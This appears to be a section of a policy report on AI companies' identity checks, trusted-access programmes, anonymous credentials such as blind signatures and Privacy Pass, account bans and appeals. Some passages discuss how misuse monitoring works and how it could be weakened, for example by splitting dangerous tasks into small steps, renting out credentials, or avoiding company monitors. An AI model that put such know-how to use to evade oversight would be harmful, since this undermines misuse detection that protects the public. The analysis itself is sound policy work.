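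For the most sensitive documents, a reporter can remove names and identifying details before uploading them, or use an open-weight model on a computer that never sends the text elsewhere. The open-weight model gives more protection, because a leaked memo may identify its source even without a name, for example if only three people received it. That model will probably be weaker than Claude or ChatGPT, but no AI company's monitor will scan the memo.

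## Verified users and anonymous credentials

When a company can't tell what someone intends from their request or from comparing accounts, it needs evidence about the person. Users can provide it through trusted access programmes, which give vetted users looser safeguards or stronger models but usually require them to identify themselves. They could instead use an anonymous credential, a cryptographic token that proves a fact about its holder without revealing who they are. Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programmes, but neither has done much with anonymous credentials.

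### Anthropic's programme for biologists

Anthropic kept professional biology blocked on Fable 5 in August 2026 but promised scientists another means of access. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives them Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology. R&D World reported that Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and at first invited only selected American organisations. Life science researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

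Like the first Mythos and Fable models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 differ only in their safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Because this small gap is an average over the whole test, we can infer little from it about a virologist whose requests nearly all trigger a fallback.

In return, an organisation has to pass Anthropic's vetting and, by default, let the company keep its prompts and answers for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic is developing a version of this monitoring that runs on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, some security customers with existing agreements against data retention can keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no such exception for biologists.

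The programme vets organisations, so a retired scientist or freelance consultant has no obvious way to join. Anthropic's separate team plan for scientists has a similar limit. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, only a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution can register and then add the rest of the lab. A junior researcher between jobs has nobody to add them, even though they know as much as they did before.

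### OpenAI's programme for security workers

OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak, or Trusted Access for Cyber. It has two levels, Blue and Red, which OpenAI describes in detail.

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
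| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Specialised security models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
| Typical work | Code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response | Penetration testing, writing exploits |

An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. The check includes a government ID and the kind of "know your customer" screening banks do, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Applicants also need a physical security key, a small device for signing in. This requirement makes sense because a stolen Daybreak account would be very useful to a criminal. But it disables password sign-in and ordinary email recovery, so a member who loses every key and recovery code may lose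 the account permanently.

Organisations have to explain their professional use, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* also asks whether they work for a government. Under the terms, the customer must cover third parties' claims if someone breaks the rules using its access, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. A bank's lawyers can assess this risk, but a charity with three employees may decide not to sign. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidies to nonprofits, maintainers of open-source software and critical infrastructure, but these lower only the price, not the liability.

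Members may work only on systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell their access. OpenAI told TechRadar that it enforces these limits through identity checks, account security, monitoring and legal attestations (*OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts connections only from internet addresses that the customer has registered. Using registered addresses this way is much better than treating an address as a sign of guilt, because the customer chooses the address and knows the rule in advance.

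Daybreak is weakest in its provision for independent researchers. Blue leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place, so a freelancer can hand over an ID, buy a security key, pass the check and still get the version of Astra that almost never writes an exploit. Blue does reduce refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI says it is working on extending this to Astra. A few individuals have Red as an exception, but individuals cannot apply for it.

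Anthropic has a comparable programme for security work, with three tiers of access. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". Security professionals who have not been vetted therefore lose a lot of access at either company.

### What vetting can and cannot establish

Like any other signal, passing vetting multiplies the odds of abuse by a likelihood ratio, which is the share of abusers admitted divided by the share of honest users admitted.

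Excluding people makes a programme safer only if it excludes a larger share of abusers than of honest professionals. Suppose a programme admits 5% of the abusers who want access and 90% of the honest professionals who need it. The odds that a member is an abuser are then 18 times lower than among everyone seeking access. If the programme admits only 30% of the honest professionals, because the rest lack an employer or live in an ineligible country, the odds are only six times lower. It still admits as many abusers, but a third as many honest professionals benefit.

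An employer's name is itself a proxy signal. It is somewhat useful because it shows that someone else has checked the person and could discipline them, but insiders can still do serious harm. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before a trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed almost any institutional check. OpenAI says on its application page that its checks will not prevent all misuse, and it keeps other safeguards for members.

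OpenAI also does not offer Daybreak in every region, though users elsewhere can still use ChatGPT with ordinary safeguards. A hospital security team in an excluded country therefore gets weaker help than a team in London against the same criminals. The age limit also excludes high-school pupils, even though teachers design some "capture the flag" exercises for them.

Identifying themselves is dangerous for some users. A researcher who analyses spyware from an activist's phone is doing the kind of defensive work Blue is for. But if the researcher lives under the government that planted the spyware, a record linking their passport to that analysis could put them in prison. They need a way to show that they are eligible without creating that record.

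### How a blind signature works

In the early 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum invented a way for someone to sign a message without seeing it. He compared it to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the slip inside. An organisation could check a person's passport, sign a sealed token and later recognise its own signature without knowing whose token it was.

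The mathematical version can use RSA, a common system for digital signatures. All the arithmetic below is modulo 33, which means dividing by 33 and keeping only the remainder. The signer publishes the modulus, 33, and a public exponent, 3, but keeps a private exponent, 7, secret. The exponents undo each other, so raising a number to the 3rd power and then raising the result to the 7th gives the original number.

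1. The user chooses a token, 5, and a secret blinding factor, 2.
2. The user blinds the token by calculating 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7. They send 7 to the signer along with their passport.
3. The signer checks the passport and signs the 7 by raising it to the 7th power. The result is 823,543, which leaves 28.
4. The user removes the blinding by dividing 28 by 2, which gives 14.
5. Later, the user shows a website the token 5 and the signature 14. The website calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5. This matches the token, so the signature is valid.

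The fourth step works because the signer's exponent acts on the token and the blinding factor separately. For a token m, blinding factor r, public exponent e, private exponent d and modulus n:

(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r (mod n)

Dividing by r leaves mᵈ, the signature on the original token, which only the signer could have made.

The signer has seen 7 and 28, and the website sees 5 and 14. Even if they share these numbers, they can't link one pair to the other. To see why, suppose the signer also served a second user, Ben, after the first, Ana.

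| User | Number sent to the signer | Number the signer returned | Blinding factor that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 28 | 2 |
| Ben | 19 | 13 | 8 |

If Ben had started with the token 5 and the blinding factor 8, he would have sent 5 × 8³ = 2,560, which leaves a remainder of 19. The signer would have returned 13, and unblinding it would have given Ben the signature 14, because 8 × 14 = 112 leaves a remainder of 13. So the token could be Ana's or Ben's, and the records don't make either more likely. This holds for any number of users, because exactly one blinding factor would turn 5 into each blinded number in the records. A faster computer wouldn't help the signer, because the user chose the blinding factor at random and never sent it.

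Real systems use moduli of more than 600 digits, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private exponent. Tokens are long random numbers, so it is practically impossible for two users to pick the same one. The signer also has to work on a scrambled version of the token, called a hash. Otherwise a forger could choose the signature 2, cube it, and have a valid signature for the token 8. Websites keep a list of used tokens so that each works only once.

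The mathematics hides the link between collecting a token and spending it, but other evidence can still reveal that link. If Ana is the only person who gets a token that day, or if she collects and spends it from the same home address, the signer and the website can guess that it was hers. A dishonest signer could also tell users' tokens apart by using a different key for each user. The usual defence is to publish one key for everyone, where users can check that they all see the same one.

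### Privacy Pass and credentials with limits

Tokens like these have been used for years, mainly to spare people CAPTCHAs. In 2017 Cloudflare began supporting Privacy Pass, a browser extension that used a close relative of the blind signature. A user solved one CAPTCHA, received a batch of blinded tokens and redeemed one each time another Cloudflare site would have shown a CAPTCHA. This especially helped people on Tor and VPNs, who saw the most CAPTCHAs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a standard version of Privacy Pass in 2024.

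Apple brought the idea to far more people in 2022, when iPhones and Macs became able to answer some website checks with what Apple calls a Private Access Token. Apple confirms that the device is genuine, and a separate company, such as Cloudflare, signs the blinded token. The website learns that somebody vouched for the visitor but not which device they have, and Apple does not learn which website they are visiting. A subscriber in Lagos can then pass a check they would have failed on their shared address alone, but only with a fairly recent Apple device, which many people there can't afford.

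A single-use token is awkward for a chatbot because a user may send hundreds of requests. Engineers at the IETF have drafted two more suitable designs. One, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, gives each user a credential that works a fixed number of times, such as 100 a day. For each request, the user's software picks an unused number from 1 to 100 and combines it with a secret to make a tag. It also proves mathematically that the number is in the allowed range, without revealing it. The service can't tell which tags belong to the same person, but a 101st request would have to reuse a number, which produces the same tag again, so the service rejects it.

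Anonymous Credit Tokens work like a prepaid card. The user spends some credits on each request and gets back a fresh credential for the rest, which the service can't link to the old one. The service could also take a deposit and keep it after an abusive request. That would penalise an abuser without identifying them, but if a classifier wrongly flagged a request, an innocent user would lose their deposit and might have trouble appealing anonymously.

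Both designs seriously hinder misuse detection by removing the link between one person's requests. Sun and colleagues' analysis suggests that a company needs this link to stop dangerous tasks split into small steps. Unlinkable tokens are therefore much better suited to checks before sign-up than to monitoring conversations.

### Proving that you are one person

In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities proposed "personhood credentials", which come closer to what an AI company needs. The credentials would let people show online that they are human without saying who they are. An issuer would give each person at most one. Using it on a website would create a pseudonym that worked only there. The website would recognise the person on every visit but could not connect them to their activity on other sites, even with the issuer's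 help.

An AI company could then limit each person to one account and review all of that account's requests together. It could also ban the pseudonym, and the person could not return with a new one. None of this requires a legal name. But the conversations under one pseudonym may still identify the writer, so pseudonyms protect privacy less than unlinkable tokens do.

Credentials can prove other facts in a similar way. Suppose a bank in Georgia signs a statement with a customer's name, birth date and country of residence. With the right cryptography, the customer can prove to Anthropic that the bank signed the statement and that the country in it is on Anthropic's list, while hiding everything else. A Russian exile could thus prove that they meet Anthropic's regional rules, which concern residence, without handing over a passport. However, a credential for a narrow fact protects anonymity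 less, since one for a licensed virologist in a small country might fit only ten people.

### What exists by late 2026

Apple's tokens are in wide use. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issues a credential to people who let a device scan their irises, and had verified more than 10 million people by mid-2025. A 2024 EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. The wallets are meant to let people prove a fact such as their age without showing a whole document. A group of cryptographers objected in 2024 that the wallets' planned signatures would still let issuers and websites link a person's activity, and recommended anonymous credentials instead.

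No major AI company is known to accept an anonymous credential in place of an identity check. OpenAI's instructions for Daybreak require an identity check and offer no anonymous alternative, and Anthropic requires a physical photo ID. Apple's tokens may help some ChatGPT visitors reach the login page without their noticing, because Cloudflare screens traffic to OpenAI's services and can accept these tokens. The tokens don't protect those visitors from a ban.

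### Issuers, resale and intent

Each choice of credential issuer leaves some people out. If governments issue credentials, a Belarusian exile whose consulate won't renew a passport probably can't get one. If universities do, people without an affiliation are excluded again. A company that scans irises can reach both groups, but they have to trust it with data they can never change. Allowing many issuers leaves fewer people out but weakens the limit on accounts per person, because someone with credentials from five issuers can open five accounts. Adler and colleagues favoured several issuers anyway, partly so that no single one would have too much power.

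Resale is a harder problem. With a limit of 100 requests per person per day, a campaign as large as the one Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would need credentials from about 30,000 people at its peak. If people rented theirs out for $5 a month, that would cost $150,000 a month, which a large technology company could easily afford. Recruiting 30,000 people is still slower and more conspicuous than registering the few thousand accounts that campaign used, and a banned credential is hard to replace. Storing a credential in a phone's secure chip makes it harder to copy, but the owner can still relay someone else's requests.

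Proving that a user is a person also doesn't show what they intend. A limit of one account per person hinders a spammer with a thousand fake accounts, but not someone who wants to build a weapon, since that person needs only one account and can prove they are human.

It therefore makes sense to use anonymous credentials and identity checks for different purposes. For ordinary access, a company mostly needs to know that one person isn't running many accounts and that the person lives where it offers the service. Anonymous credentials can establish both. For help with modifying a virus or breaking into a hardened operating system, one abuser can do so much damage that asking for a name is reasonable, although some honest people can't safely give one. A trusted organisation, such as a university or a press freedom group, could vouch for a few of them, such as spyware researchers, and keep their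 names on record without sharing them with the company.

### Google's mistaken suspension

Neither method eliminates false positives, and a case at Google in November 2026 shows how much depends on what happens after one. On November 28, the developer Noah Dunnagan posted that Google had disabled his account. He said the ban came while he was trying to complete an identity check that Antigravity, Google's AI programming tool, required before he could use its models (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) reported that Google claimed in its message that a bot had created or used the account alongside several others.

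Millions of people saw the post. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind publicly promised a fix, and Dunnagan had his account back within a day. On November 30 Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said it had nothing to do with AI usage, blaming automated systems that look for hijacked accounts. Dunnagan's version is compatible with this, since an unusual attempt to verify an account could look like a hijacking, but Google has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell whether that is what happened.

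Developers were alarmed because a Google account often holds a person's email, photos and the means to reset their other passwords, whereas losing Claude means losing one tool. Google replied that when people misuse Gemini or Antigravity, its standard approach is to warn them first and then disable only that service. This is a good rule, but it did not apply to Dunnagan because Google's system had flagged a different kind of suspected abuse.

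Google's remedy was to let more people recover suspended accounts by text message. This is an improvement for most users because it takes minutes and doesn't depend on a viral post. Entering a code sent to a number the owner registered years ago is good evidence that the user is the owner. If the number is new, the code proves only that someone has a phone, and professional abusers can rent numbers cheaply.

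The remedy also requires a phone number. Many countries make people show ID to buy a SIM card, so for a dissident, giving Google a number can be much the same as giving it a name. A phone company under government control could also read the code sent to that number and take over the account. Google could offer recovery methods that do not need a number, such as a security key or a printed code saved earlier.

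### Recourse as part of accuracy

A company usually measures its error rate at the moment it flags a user. An error fixed in ten minutes is very different for that user from one that is never fixed, so any measure of accuracy should include the chance of correction.

Suppose a company wrongly bans 1,000 people, 30% of them appeal, and reviewers restore the accounts of 80% of those who appeal. Then 240 people get their accounts back and 760 do not. Even with perfect reviewers, 700 would stay banned. If 90% appealed and reviewers still restored 80% of those accounts, only 280 would stay banned. In this example, getting people to appeal matters much more than improving the review. Few of the users Anthropic bans ever appeal.

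People can appeal a ban only if they know that it happened and why, so the company has to tell them both through a channel that still works afterward. It can name the general ground, such as location, payment or content, without revealing how it detected the problem. An exile who knows that the problem is location can then send a rental contract to show where they live, instead of only insisting that they did nothing wrong.

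Whoever reviews a ban needs information beyond the signals that triggered it. The review would be better if the reviewer had the user's explanation and had taken no part in the first decision.

In August 2026, several members of OpenAI's trusted access programme wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that their approved access had disappeared without notice. One said that support staff blamed a technical issue and told them to verify again, but that the new check found them ineligible. Support could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

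OpenAI has since confirmed that it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It called this "our error" and apologised. The statement does not make clear whether the fault had excluded eligible people or admitted ineligible ones, so the second check may have been right. But affected members still have to apply again, with no guarantee of approval, and support staff cannot override a denial or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI has a similar rule for organisations seeking verification on its developer platform. A company may have good reasons to stop front-line staff from overriding denials, since a persuasive applicant could manipulate them. It could still give a small, separate team the power to correct mistakes.

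Starting with a lighter step than a ban reduces the harm to wrongly flagged users before anyone appeals. A company that suspects a stolen account can ask for the security key, and one that suspects automation can slow the account down. If it has to suspend someone, it can let them download their files first, unless the files themselves are dangerous. An immediate ban makes sense when waiting could cause serious harm, as with an attack in progress. Most of the signals in this report, such as a VPN or a foreign passport, don't indicate anything that urgent.

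### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act turns some of this into law. Under Article 17, a hosting service that suspends an account over illegal or forbidden content must tell the user which facts it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to contest the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and forbids them from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body.

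AI services fit these categories badly. A hosting service stores what users provide, while an online platform also spreads it to the public, which a private chat does not do. The Commission's decision to treat ChatGPT as a very large search engine adds duties such as assessing risks to society, but it does not by itself give banned users access to the complaint system or the outside review, because those rules apply to platforms. Article 17 concerns decisions about what a user posted or stored, so a company could argue that it does not cover a ban over location or a suspicious sign-up.

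The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies more broadly. Article 22 restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The rule still applies if a human merely approves whatever the software recommends. A company can make such decisions if it needs them for a contract or has the person's explicit consent, but it must then let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result. Losing access to a chatbot may not be significant enough for a casual user, but a freelancer who earns a living with it has a stronger case. The law protects people in the EU whatever their citizenship, so a Russian exile in Berlin can invoke it against an American AI company, while one in Tbilisi generally cannot.
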